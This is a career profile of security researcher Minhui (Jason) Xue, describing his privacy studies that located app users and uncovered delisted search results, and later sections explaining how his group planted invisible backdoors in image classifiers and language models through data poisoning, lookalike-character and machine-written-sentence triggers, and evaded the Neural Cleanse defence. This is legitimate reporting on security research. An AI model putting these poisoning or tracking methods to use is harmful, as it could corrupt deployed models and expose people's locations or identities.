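# Minhui (Jason) Xue: a career from online privacy research to AI security at CSIRO's Data61

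## Posts, honours and service to the field

Minhui Xue, who also publishes as Jason Xue, is a computer security researcher who leads AI security work at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He works on the security and privacy of machine learning systems, the security of ordinary software, and measurement studies, which collect data from live services or networks to find out how they behave. In his doctoral papers of the mid-2010s, which were largely measurement studies, he examined what social apps and search engines reveal about people. He began studying attacks on machine learning before he finished his PhD, and they are now the main focus of his job.

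Four kinds of attack recur in that work, and an email spam filter can illustrate them all. The filter is a model, meaning a program that has learned from thousands of sorted messages to tell junk from real mail. *Data poisoning* is tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model makes errors. For example, a spammer might open hundreds of accounts and mark junk as "not spam", which teaches the next version of the filter to let it in. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, which works normally until a chosen signal, the *trigger*, appears in its input. A filter with a backdoor might stop all the usual junk but pass any message containing the words "purple teapot". *Evasion* is changing an input until the model misclassifies it, without altering the model itself, as when a spammer writes "fr3e m0ney" to get past the filter. *Membership inference* is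 working out whether a given record or person's data was used in training. An attacker might send the filter test messages and judge from its confidence whether a woman's private letters were among the examples, which would violate her privacy even if the filter made no mistakes.

### Degrees and posts

The degrees and posts below come from Xue's CV as of April 2026. The student visits come from *Dr Jason Xue*, a University of Adelaide staff profile last updated in March 2022.

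| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2013 | BSc, pure and applied mathematics | East China Normal University, Shanghai |
| 2012 | Visiting student | New York University |
| 2013–2018 | PhD, computer science | East China Normal University |
| 2016–2017 | Visiting PhD student | Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, New York University |
| 2017 | Visiting PhD student | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
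| 2017 | Visiting PhD student | KU Leuven, Belgium |
| 2017–2018 | Visiting PhD student | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore |
| 2018–2019 | Postdoctoral research fellow | Optus Macquarie University Cyber Security Hub, Sydney |
| 2018–2019 | Visiting research scientist | CSIRO's Data61 |
| 2019–2022 | Lecturer (assistant professor) | University of Adelaide |
| 2022– | Senior Research Scientist, team lead for AI Security | CSIRO's Data61 |
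| 2024– | Adjunct Senior Research Scientist | Responsible AI Research Centre, Adelaide University |
| 2025– | Adjunct Senior Research Fellow | University of Melbourne |

Keith W. Ross supervised Xue's PhD. Xue's lectureship at Adelaide was "continuing", the Australian term for permanent, so he gave up a secure university job to join CSIRO. He has since kept university ties through the two adjunct posts, which attach a researcher to a university without full-time employment there. RAID's *Full Program* (2025), the schedule of an intrusion research conference where he had a paper, already listed the Adelaide post alongside his Data61 affiliation.

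Sources describe Xue's position at Data61 slightly differently. In a short biography from May 2026, he calls himself lead of the AI Security "sub-team". CSIRO's staff directory listed him in November 2025 as "Senior Research Scientist, Supervisor", and he is one of two supervisors under the research team leader, Seyit Camtepe, in CSIRO's Cyber Security Automation and Orchestration (CySA) Team. These descriptions are compatible if AI Security is a small group within a larger team, which seems most likely.

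### Why conferences matter in computer security

In computer security, conference papers count more than journal articles, unlike in most sciences, where a conference talk is a minor matter. Researchers submit complete papers, a program committee of other researchers reviews them and decides which to accept, and the conference publishes the accepted papers as finished work. The field favours conferences partly for their speed, since an attack on current software quickly becomes outdated.

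The four most important annual conferences in computer security are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P, or "Oakland" after its former location), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their equivalents in software engineering, where Xue also publishes, are ICSE, FSE and ASE. Papers at these conferences help a researcher's career roughly as much as articles in leading journals do in other fields.

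Xue was one of 356 members of the committee that reviewed papers for USENIX Security 2024. The program's chairs, Balzarotti and Xu (2024), reported in *Opening Remarks and Awards* that authors submitted 2,276 papers over three deadlines and that the chairs rejected 100 of them without review. The committee wrote 6,688 reviews, about 19 per member and three per reviewed paper, and its members exchanged 23,287 comments while debating what to accept. The acceptance rate was between 17.3% and 18.9%, depending on the outcome of 35 papers still in revision when the meeting opened. Machine learning security, Xue's area, had 975 rejected papers, more than any other topic.

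The Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2024 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2024) describes how a committee of 116, again including Xue, handled 682 complete submissions to NDSS. Each paper first got two reviews, and went on to a second round if either reviewer found merit in it. After all the reviews were in, authors could write a rebuttal, and reviewers then had to update their reviews in response. Some papers went back for minor or major revision. In the end, NDSS accepted 140 papers, or 20.5%.

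Reviewers have real power at the revision stage. Balzarotti and Xu reported that USENIX Security 2024 eventually accepted 98.7% of papers sent back for major revision and 99.3% of those sent back for minor revision, so a request for changes is close to an acceptance. Committee members often also act as "shepherds", guiding authors through the changes.

This committee work is voluntary, as the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026) acknowledge. Members help decide what the field publishes, and an invitation shows that the chairs trust their judgement. A single invitation is a modest distinction, since committees have several hundred members. Repeated invitations mean more because the chairs change from year to year, so several sets of chairs have chosen the same person.

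### Committees, editorships and reviewing awards

Xue has had such a run at three of the four main security conferences. He lists most of the roles below in *Editorial Service*. His University of Adelaide profile lists the 2021 seat at AsiaCCS, the Asian sister conference of CCS, and his short biography lists the posts at the Web Conference (WWW), where an area chair oversees reviewing for one topic. PETS is the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, ESORICS is a European security conference, and AISC is the Australasian Information Security Conference.

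| Year | Program committees | Other roles | Reviewing award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2020 | PETS | | |
| 2021 | S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS, CCS, AsiaCCS, ICSE, PETS, ESORICS | | |
| 2022 | USENIX Security, NDSS, CCS, ICSE, PETS | Co-chair, AISC | |
| 2023 | S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS, CCS, ICSE, FSE | Co-chair, SecTL workshop | Distinguished Reviewer, FSE |
| 2024 | USENIX Security, NDSS, CCS | Area chair, WWW; co-chair, SecTL and LAMPS workshops | Distinguished Reviewer, NDSS |
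| 2025 | S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS | Area chair, WWW; co-chair, AISC, SecTL and LAMPS workshops | |

The SecTL workshop, held alongside AsiaCCS, covers secure and trustworthy deep learning. LAMPS, at CCS, covers the privacy and safety of large AI models.

The conferences' own lists confirm the later entries. Xue is listed on the 2024 committees of USENIX Security and NDSS, in ACM CCS's *Program Committee* (2024) under the machine learning and security track, and on the NDSS 2025 committee. He is not among the 274 members of the NDSS 2026 committee, and his own list also stops at 2025. The one real discrepancy concerns S&P 2021. Xue's *Editorial Service* and Adelaide profile both include it, but his short biography gives only 2023 and 2025. That biography also leaves out PETS and ESORICS, so the missing year is more likely an omission than a correction.

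Xue's reviewing award from FSE is better supported than the one from NDSS. ESEC/FSE's *Awards* (2023) lists Xue as one of twelve distinguished reviewers at FSE, then titled ESEC/FSE. The evidence for the NDSS award is Xue's own CV and biography. The NDSS Symposium (2024) announced prizes for papers, research artifacts and posters, but none for reviewers. This is weak evidence against the award, because a conference may thank its reviewers at the meeting and leave them out of the press notice.

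NDSS certainly gave such awards a year later, and the chairs explained their method in the NDSS Symposium's *Award Session* (2025). They chose 19 of 167 reviewers, based on how many reviews each person wrote (up to 27) and how many papers they shepherded, how others rated the reviews, and the chairs' own experience of working with each reviewer. They passed over people whose scores were consistently too high or too low.

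Xue is an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. Both journals had published papers of his on attacks against machine learning by 2021. He has been a guest editor for a special issue on trustworthy AI in *IEEE Security & Privacy* magazine. He gives no dates for these three roles. He is a Senior Member of both the IEEE and the ACM, the two large professional societies in computing.

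### Paper awards

Xue's CV has eight awards for papers, and seven of them have an identifiable winner.

| Year | Award | Paper | Xue's place among the authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Best Paper, IEEE International Symposium on Security and Privacy in Social Networks and Big Data | Not identified | |
| 2017 | Research Forum Award, Deep Learning Security Workshop, Singapore | *Do We Need Original Data for Training?* | 2nd of 6 |
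| 2018 | Distinguished Paper, ASE | *DeepGauge* | 5th of 12 |
| 2021 | Best Paper runner-up, CCS | *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* | 5th of 7 |
| 2022 | Best Student Paper, AISC | *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* | 4th of 4 |
| 2023 | Distinguished Paper, FSE | *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* | 2nd of 9 |
| 2024 | Distinguished Paper, USENIX Security | *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* | 3rd of 8 |
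| 2025 | Distinguished Paper, NDSS | *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* | 2nd of 5 |

The Adelaide profile lists the winning paper for each award from 2017 to 2022, and the conferences announced the last three of these awards. Neither the CV nor the profile gives a paper title for the 2015 prize, and the profile's publication list starts only in 2016.

Every identified winner from 2017 on concerns machine learning except *Dissecting Malware in the Wild*. *DeepGauge* is about measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, and the 2021 runner-up is about backdoors in language models. The three most recent winners cover, in order, testing malware detectors, faults that an attacker injects into the code running a neural network, and altering data so that models trained on it perform poorly.

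Distinguished paper awards are selective, though several papers can receive one at the same conference. USENIX Security gave the award to 18 of the 417 papers in its 2024 program, and FSE gave it to 12 papers in 2023. The NDSS Symposium gave it to 12 of 211 papers in 2025. Its program chairs chose 37 candidates based on review scores and the reviewers' expertise and confidence. A committee of five then sorted the candidates into six subject groups so that no one area could win all the awards. Each member ranked a top three in every group except those where they had a conflict of interest, and the best two papers from each group won.

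The AISC prize is less significant than these. It is an award for student work at a regional conference, which Xue co-chaired the same year.

Xue is not the first author of any of the seven winning papers. In this field the first author is usually whoever did most of the hands-on work, very often a student, and supervisors and senior collaborators are listed later. The awards are therefore better evidence about the groups he has worked in than about him alone. Haojin Zhu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote at least three of the winners, in 2017, 2021 and 2024. Their collaboration goes back to 2016, the year before Xue's visit to Zhu's university.

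### The IEEE career award, other prizes and grants

Xue's only outside honour for his work as a whole is the Award for Excellence (Middle Career Researcher) from the IEEE Technical Committee on Scalable Computing (TCSC). Scalable computing is the study of systems that can grow to very large numbers of machines or users. According to the committee's *TCSC Awards and Winners*, the award recognises influential and continuing contributions to the field and its applications, and typically goes to people five to fifteen years past the PhD. Someone other than the candidate must make the nomination, in at most 500 words and with up to three letters of support.

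According to Xue's CV, his citation is for "contributions to systems security and privacy and the responsible development of artificial intelligence". This work is not closely related to scalable computing in the narrow sense, but the committee has honoured security researchers before, including Haojin Zhu in 2020.

Xue dates the award to 2025, but IEEE TCSC lists him among the four winners for 2024 and names four other people for 2025. Chen (2025), in *Call for Nominations (CFN)*, was still inviting nominations for the 2025 round on 16 September of that year. Xue probably received the 2024 award in 2025 and dated it accordingly. Either way, he was near the junior end of the usual range because his PhD dates from 2018 and he had only just passed the five-year mark in January 2024.

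Xue has also received awards from his employers. He won the Faculty Award of Overall Awesome at Adelaide in 2021, Data61's Science Excellence Award in 2023 and 2024, and its Collaboration Award in 2025.

Xue has also shared in several competitive grants. He was a co-investigator on an Australian Research Council project on cryptography that ran from 2021 to 2023, and on a 2021 Google Research Scholar Award for automatically generating code that resists quantum computers. A second Research Council project, for 2024 to 2026, concerns whether modern apps comply with privacy rules. Two further grants date from 2024. One, with Swinburne University of Technology, is for securing the AI in virtual and augmented reality equipment for health care. The other, under a joint program of CSIRO and the US National Science Foundation, is for responsible AI in energy networks and runs to 2027.

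## Doctoral research on privacy in social apps and search engines, 2013 to 2018

Xue earned his doctorate from East China Normal University. His supervisor, Keith W. Ross, was a professor of computer science at New York University (NYU) and a dean at NYU Shanghai, a campus that NYU founded jointly with East China Normal.

Xue's papers from 2015 and 2016 list both East China Normal and NYU Shanghai as his affiliations, but NYU's press releases vary. *Researchers find weak spots in Europe's 'Right to be Forgotten' data privacy* (2016) describes him as "a doctoral student at NYU Shanghai", while *Hold that Yak*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, groups him with East China Normal. Most likely he was enrolled at East China Normal and did much of his research with Ross's group at NYU Shanghai.

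Haifeng Qian, a professor at East China Normal University, worked with Xue on two studies of location privacy, and Yong Liu of NYU's computer science department in New York also worked on the first. Xue was first author on all four studies described below, but not on the prize-winning papers.

### Locating people through distance bands

In the early 2010s, apps such as WeChat, Momo and Skout showed users a list of nearby strangers and the distance to each. The first versions gave exact distances, which let an attacker work out where a stranger was. Someone 176 metres away must be on a circle of that radius, and circles drawn from three different places cross at a single point. The attacker did not need to travel, because a phone can report false GPS coordinates to an app. Ding, Peddinti and Ross (2014), in *Stalking Beijing from Timbuktu*, had already combined false coordinates with automated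 tapping and text recognition to track users in any city from anywhere in the world.

The apps then began to report distances in bands. WeChat, for example, reported a person 368 metres away as "within 400 metres". In a 2015 workshop paper, *I Know Where You Are*, Xue, Liu and colleagues proved that such bands do not hide a user's location. The journal version, *Thwarting location privacy protection in location-based social discovery services* (Xue, Liu and colleagues), appeared in 2016.

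Suppose an app reports distance in bands of 10 metres, as Momo did, and a user stands 47.4 metres from the attacker's first false location. The app reports "within 50 metres", so the attacker knows only that the distance is between 40 and 50 metres. The attacker then moves the false location straight back in three-metre steps. After one step, the app reports "within 60 metres", so the user is at least 50 metres from the new location and therefore at least 47 from the first. After four steps, or 12 metres, the app still reports "within 60 metres", so the user is less than 60 metres from that location and therefore less than 48 from the first. These two extra readings reduce the uncertainty from ten metres to one.

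The three-metre step works because the first ten multiples of three all end in different digits, so wherever the user stands, some steps will fall just on either side of a band's edge. Five-metre steps would leave an uncertainty of five metres, because multiples of five end only in 5 or 0. In general, the step and the width of the band must have no common factor above 1. If they meet this condition, wider bands require more readings, but not many more, because each reading can halve the remaining range. For WeChat's 100-metre bands, the paper's formula gives 36 false locations.

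That count covers the realistic case, where the user is not on the attacker's line. The method first finds the point on the line closest to the user. It uses false locations far along the line, because a small sideways gap barely changes a long distance. The attacker does this along three lines at 60 degrees to one another. Each line yields a strip one metre wide that contains the user, and the three strips overlap in an area of at most √3/2 (about 0.87) square metres.

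This figure is a theoretical bound, and Xue and colleagues reported no test on a live app. Their proof assumes that the app knows exactly where the user is, but a phone's GPS is often wrong by several metres. It also assumes that the bands have the same width at any distance. WeChat used kilometre-wide bands for anyone more than 1,000 metres away, so an attacker on WeChat would have to keep every false location close to the target. The attack also works only on people who use the "nearby" feature. Still, the bands gave much less protection than they seemed to.

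This work probably also earned Xue his 2015 best paper award, though his CV doesn't name the winning paper. The online bibliography *Minhui Xue* lists only one paper of his from the symposium that gave the award. *Attacks and Defenses in Location-Based Social Networks* takes "a heuristic number theory approach" to the same subject.

### Tracing anonymous posts on Yik Yak

Yik Yak was an app for anonymous messages, or "yaks", that only people nearby could read. It launched in 2013 and became popular on American campuses, where students used it for gossip and sometimes for harassment. The app did not show how far away a message had been posted, even as a range, so an attacker could observe only whether the message appeared at a given place.

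That was enough, and Ross explained the principle in *Yik Yak Could Lose Anonymity* (2016), a report in NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News. A message might disappear 500 metres north of some point but still be visible 300 metres south of it. With enough such observations, one can predict where its author was.

Xue, Ballard and colleagues (2016), in *You can yak but you can't hide*, automated the process. Their program, run from Shanghai, fed the app false coordinates in and around two American campuses and recorded which messages appeared at each spot. They then used supervised machine learning to train a model to predict where a message was posted from the spots where it was visible. They analysed only messages they had posted themselves, so they knew the correct location of each one.

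The model's predictions were wrong by an average of 106 metres (nearly 350 feet). In a second experiment, each message came from one of the nine residential colleges of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the researchers identified the right college every time. NYU Tandon slightly overstated the accuracy when it announced that they could locate messages "to within 300 feet", because the average error was larger than that and many individual errors must have been larger still.

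The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because choosing among nine known sites is much easier than finding an unknown one. Ross said that the method could narrow a message down to a building, but an error of 106 metres could cover several buildings on a dense campus. Even knowing the right building would not identify the author without further information. Ross gave the example of a professor who traces an insulting message to a dormitory and then checks the housing records. This could well identify the author if there were a few dozen candidates and the message was about a particular class.

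Xue told Washington Square News that he wanted to inform the public about the risk, not to expose the people behind controversial posts. The group warned Yik Yak and suggested that it get better at detecting false GPS coordinates or show the same messages everywhere on a campus, which would leave nothing to compare. Ross said that Yik Yak's chief technology officer was "definitely quite concerned" and that the company was working on the problem.

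Yik Yak's users had never been anonymous to the company. Naked Security's *"Anonymous" Yik Yak users can be tracked down, say researchers* pointed out that the company logged the GPS coordinates and internet address behind every message and could give them to the police. The study showed that outsiders could also trace users to some extent, without a warrant.

The app shut down in 2017 and later returned under the same name with a worse flaw. Vice's *Anonymous Social Media App Yik Yak Exposed Users’ Precise Locations* reported that anyone with the right tools could obtain a post's exact location and a unique ID for its author. Engadget's *Anonymous social app Yik Tak left users' precise locations exposed* put the accuracy at 10 to 15 feet. David Teather, a computer science student, found the flaw by inspecting the data the app received. Every message came with coordinates, so he did not need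 machine learning.

### Undoing the "right to be forgotten"

Xue's best-known study as a student applied similar reasoning to Google. In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove links to "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" information about them. This became known as the right to be forgotten. The page itself stays online, and Google hides the link only from searches that include the person's name. If John Doe gets an article about his trip to Shanghai delisted, it will still appear in a search for "trip to Shanghai" but not in one for "John Doe".

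Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, asked whether outsiders could discover which links Google had delisted, and at whose request. Google notifies websites when it delists their pages, and the study used links that four British news organisations had republished after being notified. There were 283 by December 2015, most of them from the BBC and the *Telegraph*. Many of the articles concerned serious matters such as sexual assault, murder and financial misconduct.

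Google does not tell the websites who made the request, but the researchers could often work it out. For each name in an article, about two on average, they searched Google's British site for the name together with the article's title. If the article did not appear, that person had very probably asked for the delisting. They identified 80 people this way, who accounted for 103 of the 283 links. As a check, they ran the same searches on google.com, which did not yet apply the European rules, and the missing article appeared every time. The method found nobody for the other 180 links, most likely because the article did not name the person who made the request.

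Finding delisted links that nobody has republished is harder. To try it, the researchers searched the website of the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* for terms related to crime and investigations, collected 85,123 articles, and extracted the names. They dropped common names and foreign news to keep the number of searches manageable, which left 4,164 articles and 6,410 pairs of a name and an article. Searches for these pairs uncovered two articles that Google had evidently delisted, along with the people who had requested the delisting.

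Finding even two shows that the attack works, but how far it would scale is less certain. The paper conjectures that an attacker with enough resources could find 30 to 40 percent of all delisted media links in the EU. That range is based on the 36 percent success rate with the British links, which may not be typical of other countries. The Spanish trial cannot confirm the range, because nobody outside Google knows how many of the 4,164 articles were delisted.

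The researchers also looked for a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. They compared interest in each person in the two months before and after the news sites republished the links. Google had search data for 22 of the 80 people, and interest rose for 10 of them. On Twitter, mentions rose for 20 of 44. So republication did not generally make people more visible, although a few had sharp peaks that could be a real effect or chance. But the news sites had republished only links, and a list with names might have done more harm.

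Xue and colleagues wrote that the law was largely working and that Google's decisions seemed fair. They recommended that Google stop notifying websites, since those notices were how the links had become public. They saw no good defence against the attack. Google could hide a delisted article whatever the search terms, but many people would regard that as censorship. They told Google about their findings and did not disclose the 80 names.

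### How the press, regulators and scholars responded

The delisting study received wide coverage. The New York Times published *Researchers Uncover a Flaw in Europe’s Tough Privacy Rules* in early June 2016, before the researchers had presented the paper. Ross told the newspaper that the attack threatened the long-term survival of the right to be forgotten. Google and the French privacy regulator, CNIL, declined to comment. The article said that celebrities and other public figures could not use the right, although the researchers counted 14 celebrities among the 80 people they had identified.

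CNIL had ordered Google to delist links on all its sites worldwide. Google resisted, and in early 2016 agreed only to hide the links on google.com from people searching within the EU. One of Xue's co-authors, Virgilio Almeida of the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, said in NYU's June release that even a worldwide rule would not stop the attack. He was right, because the attack compares searches on a single European site and uses google.com only as a check. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European law does not require worldwide delisting.

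Columbia Journalism Review's *A loophole in the Right to Be Forgotten* (2016) noted in July that nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It described Ross as a supporter of the right who thought Google was already open enough about its decisions. Other scholars had called for more openness, but Ross and his co-authors feared that more detail would help attackers.

The most substantial criticism came from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. On an internet policy mailing list, Mantelero (2016) called the *New York Times* headline misleading. He noted that the advice to stop notifying websites matched what European regulators had already requested. He also argued that the right to be forgotten was meant only to keep information from appearing in a search for someone's name, not to erase it, so a determined researcher's ability to find it did not refute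 the law.

This answers the headline well but the study less well. The attack reveals a new fact, that a particular person asked for an article to be hidden. If someone published a long list of such names and links, the information would be easy to find again, which the law is meant to prevent.

### Using the same kind of data to study migration

The last of the four studies, *Sensing the Chinese Diaspora* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), applied these techniques to social science. It used WeChat's "People Nearby" feature to compare the Chinese populations of 32 cities outside China. Surveys and censuses are slow and miss many people, whereas Chinese people all over the world used WeChat. The paper appeared at a data mining workshop in Beijing in November 2019, after Xue had moved to Australia, but the data dates from his time as a student.

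On four Saturdays in June and July 2016, phones in Shanghai reported false coordinates that placed them at the city hall of each city at 3 p.m. local time. Software scrolled through the list of people nearby and took over 75,000 screenshots, and a text recognition program extracted the text. The screenshots showed 6,308 different users within two kilometres of the city halls. Three Chinese students judged from photos, names and posts that 3,205 of them were ethnic Chinese.

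As in the other three studies, the researchers used answers that any user could get, without breaking into anything. They requested these answers many times, from different positions or with different search terms, and drew conclusions from the pattern. Leaks of this kind are hard to fix because the revealing answers are often what the service exists to provide, as with an app for meeting people nearby, which has to show who is nearby.

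Prato, an Italian textile city near Florence, had the most Chinese users, with 287. Relative to population, it had more than twice as many as the next city, Suva in Fiji. This is encouraging for the method, since Prato is known for a large Chinese community that has developed since the early 1990s. Few of the Chinese users there wrote anything in Italian, which the authors took as a possible sign of low assimilation.

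San Francisco ranked lower than its long-established Chinese population would suggest. The authors gave two likely reasons, both general weaknesses of the method. Most people who use the feature are between 18 and 35, so the count misses older residents, and a single reading at city hall covers only a small part of a large city. Tourists and business travellers may also inflate the count, as the authors' explanation for Suva implies. The results are therefore a rough guide to where young Chinese people were in mid-2016 and cannot replace a census.

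In the earlier studies, the Yik Yak researchers analysed only their own messages, and the delisting paper had a section on ethics. *Sensing the Chinese Diaspora* hides the names in its sample screenshot but does not discuss whether thousands of WeChat users would have agreed to let strangers collect their profiles and label them by ethnicity.

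## The move to attacks on machine learning, 2016 to 2022

In his doctoral research, Xue used machine learning to analyse data, for example to trace messages on Yik Yak. In 2016 he also began working on security software that relied on machine learning, and by 2017 he was studying how an attacker could corrupt such software.

### From detecting malware to misleading the detector

In 2016, Xue, Sen Chen, Haojin Zhu and two others presented StormDroid, a system for detecting malicious Android apps. It learned from labelled examples which combinations of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the phone functions it uses, suggest malware. StormDroid classified 93.8% of apps correctly, according to the group's next study, *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017).

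That study began with malicious apps that StormDroid had wrongly classified as harmless, some of which seemed to be in disguise. One, under the name Polaris Office, declared seven permissions that it never used. When the researchers deleted these and ran StormDroid again, it classified the app as malicious. A fake copy of WhatsApp contained harmless code that had no role in the app but made it look more normal.

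The researchers then simulated data poisoning by three attackers. The "weak" attacker knows nothing about the detector and adds features at random. The "strong" one knows which features the detector uses, has access to its training data and can alter some of the features. The "sophisticated" one can alter almost all of them. An algorithm chose the changes most likely to make malware look harmless. It mainly added features, since removing them might stop the malware from working.

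They trained detectors on 8,000 malicious and 8,000 harmless apps and tested them on 4,000 others. Without an attack, a detector using a support vector machine, a standard method, missed 4.9% of malware. The table shows how much malware it missed under attack, with and without the group's defence, KuafuDet.

| Attacker | Malware missed without the defence | Malware missed with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
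| Weak | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Strong | 49.8% | 10.0% |
| Sophisticated | 62.6% | 12.6% |

Random tampering did little harm, but an attacker who knew the features could make the detector nearly useless. Three detectors from other research groups did even worse against the sophisticated attacker, missing 69% to 80% of malware.

KuafuDet looks for disguised malware by comparing each suspicious app with the apps the detector rates as most clearly malicious and most clearly harmless. It relabels apps that are likely to be disguised malware and retrains the detector. This method depends on the attacker not having tampered with the reference apps. It can also produce false alarms, because legitimate messaging apps do many of the same things as malware.

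The study has elements of both poisoning and evasion. Its algorithm keeps altering a malicious app until an existing model misclassifies it, as an attacker preparing for evasion would. Its real examples were apps that had got past a finished detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) still classes what appears to be this study as poisoning. The experiments altered lists of features, and the researchers left matching these lists to working malicious apps for future work.

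### DeepGauge and the testing of neural networks

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) treats the reliability of machine learning as a software testing problem. Software testers measure "coverage", the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run, because tests cannot reveal a fault in an instruction they never run. A neural network has few such instructions, and its behaviour comes instead from thousands of simple units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number. DeepGauge records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides that range into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. It also counts how often the tests push a neuron outside its usual range, where unexpected errors may occur. Xue and his co-authors wanted such a measure because high accuracy on a set of test images is weak evidence of how a network will handle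 situations that the set leaves out.

Their evidence was that coverage rose when they added images designed to fool the network. In one small network that reads handwritten digits, coverage of the unusual ranges rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. But adding the images also doubled the size of the test set, which could raise coverage by itself. Junjie Chen, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), using one of DeepGauge's measures. Adding 5,000 ordinary images to a test set raised coverage from 58.5% to 64.5%, slightly more than adding 5,000 deceptive ones did. When they compared test sets of equal size, DeepGauge's measures were generally poor predictors of how many errors a test set would reveal.

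In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for language models. They found that inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. Coverage was better at showing how varied a test set was than whether it exposed errors. DeepGauge helped start a line of research, but its main promise, that higher coverage would mean finding more faults, has not held up well.

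### Backdoors that people cannot see in images

Xue's best-known attacks from his Adelaide years are two kinds of backdoor, both developed with Shaofeng Li and Haojin Zhu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Early backdoors in image classifiers often had triggers that a person checking the images might notice, such as a small bright square. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) tried to make the trigger invisible to people but still detectable by the model. A journal published the work in 2020.

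The attacker in this study has a lot of access. In the main scenario, the attacker is a dishonest cloud company that trains models for customers. The company can retrain a working model on a mix of normal and poisoned images, then hand over the result. The customer tests the model on ordinary images and sees nothing wrong.

One version of the attack uses steganography to hide a string of text in an image through tiny changes to the colours, and needs some of the original training images. The other version, which doesn't need them, computes a pattern that strongly activates a chosen neuron, while limiting how visible the pattern is. In both versions, the attacker adds the trigger (the hidden text or the pattern) to some training images and gives them a false label, so that the model learns to connect the trigger with that label.

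The hidden text worked with little poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers poisoned 4% of the images in one class, or about 200 of the 50,000 training images. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 96.6% of test images with the trigger. For road signs, they had to poison more of the data, 22% of one class, to reach a success rate of 95.1%.

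In another test on road signs, the model misclassified 92.6% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 96.8%, compared with 97.3% for a model retrained without the trigger. Results for handwritten digits varied more. The attack's success rate was 68.2% for the least successful pair of digits, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 3.3 percentage points.

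The version with faint patterns worked on images of any class. With 5% of all the training data poisoned, it succeeded 96.4% to 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, and normal accuracy fell from 92.5% to about 91%.

The evidence that people cannot see the triggers comes from two formulas that estimate how similar two images look, rather than from trials with people. Images with the hidden text scored almost the same as untouched images. Li and colleagues argued that extra noise would destroy their triggers, so such a trigger on a real road sign would probably not survive being photographed. The attack suits someone who can alter the image file itself.

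The researchers tested one defence, Neural Cleanse, which checks whether an unusually small change can make a model assign every image to the same class. It detected all three variants of the faint pattern when the trigger worked on images of any class. It missed the backdoor when the trigger worked on images of only one class, or when the researchers planted a separate backdoor for each of the 43 types of road sign, so that no type stood out. The single-class attacks poisoned half or all of the images in that class, which is far more poisoned data than the best results above used.

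The abstract also claims success against another defence, TABOR, but the paper reports no test against TABOR and only argues that the attack would get past several other defences. The study therefore shows that an attacker who knows how Neural Cleanse works can avoid it, a narrower result than the abstract suggests.

### Backdoors in language models

The second attack, from *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, needs much less access. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the model's design and controls less than 3% of its training data. Such an attacker could post poisoned text on websites and wait for developers to collect it.

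Text is harder to alter unnoticed than an image because a misspelled word or an odd sentence stands out. One of the two triggers uses lookalike characters, such as the Cyrillic "е", which looks the same as the Latin "e" to a reader but is a different character to software. The models in the study did not recognise the altered words and replaced them with a marker for unknown text, which served as a clear signal for the backdoor.

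A spelling checker could catch that trick, so the other trigger is a whole sentence written by a language model. The sentence differs each time and fits the text before it. The backdoor responds to subtle statistical differences between machine and human writing rather than to particular words. To check this, the researchers trained the backdoor with sentences on topics such as law and religion, then tested it with sentences about the military and monsters.

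They tried both triggers on three tasks. A backdoored filter for toxic comments let abuse through. An English-to-French translator added a false sentence about an election, where a real attacker could instead add a link to a fraudulent site. A system that answers questions about a passage gave a fixed answer that the attacker had chosen.

| Task | Trigger | Training data poisoned | Success rate |
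| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | Lookalike characters | 0.3% (87 comments) | 97.9% |
| Toxic comments | Generated sentence | 3% (876 comments) | 97% |
| Translation | Lookalike characters | 0.05% (about 20,000 sentence pairs) | Nearly 100% |
| Translation | Generated sentence | Under 0.5% (about 200,000 sentence pairs) | Over 95% |
| Question answering | Lookalike characters | 0.03% (27 questions) | Over 90% |
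| Question answering | Generated sentence | 0.5% (421 questions) | 91.4% |

The backdoored models performed their normal tasks about as well as clean models. The toxic comment filter scored 95.3 with the lookalike backdoor and 94.7 with the generated sentences, compared with 94.8 for a clean model. Scores for translation and question answering also stayed close to those of clean models, and some were slightly higher.

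The attack has practical limits. In the question answering test, the attacker had to insert the false answer into the passage as well as controlling the question. In translation, a trigger of three lookalike characters worked 99.8% of the time at the start of a sentence, where it had appeared in training, but only 5.7% of the time at the end.

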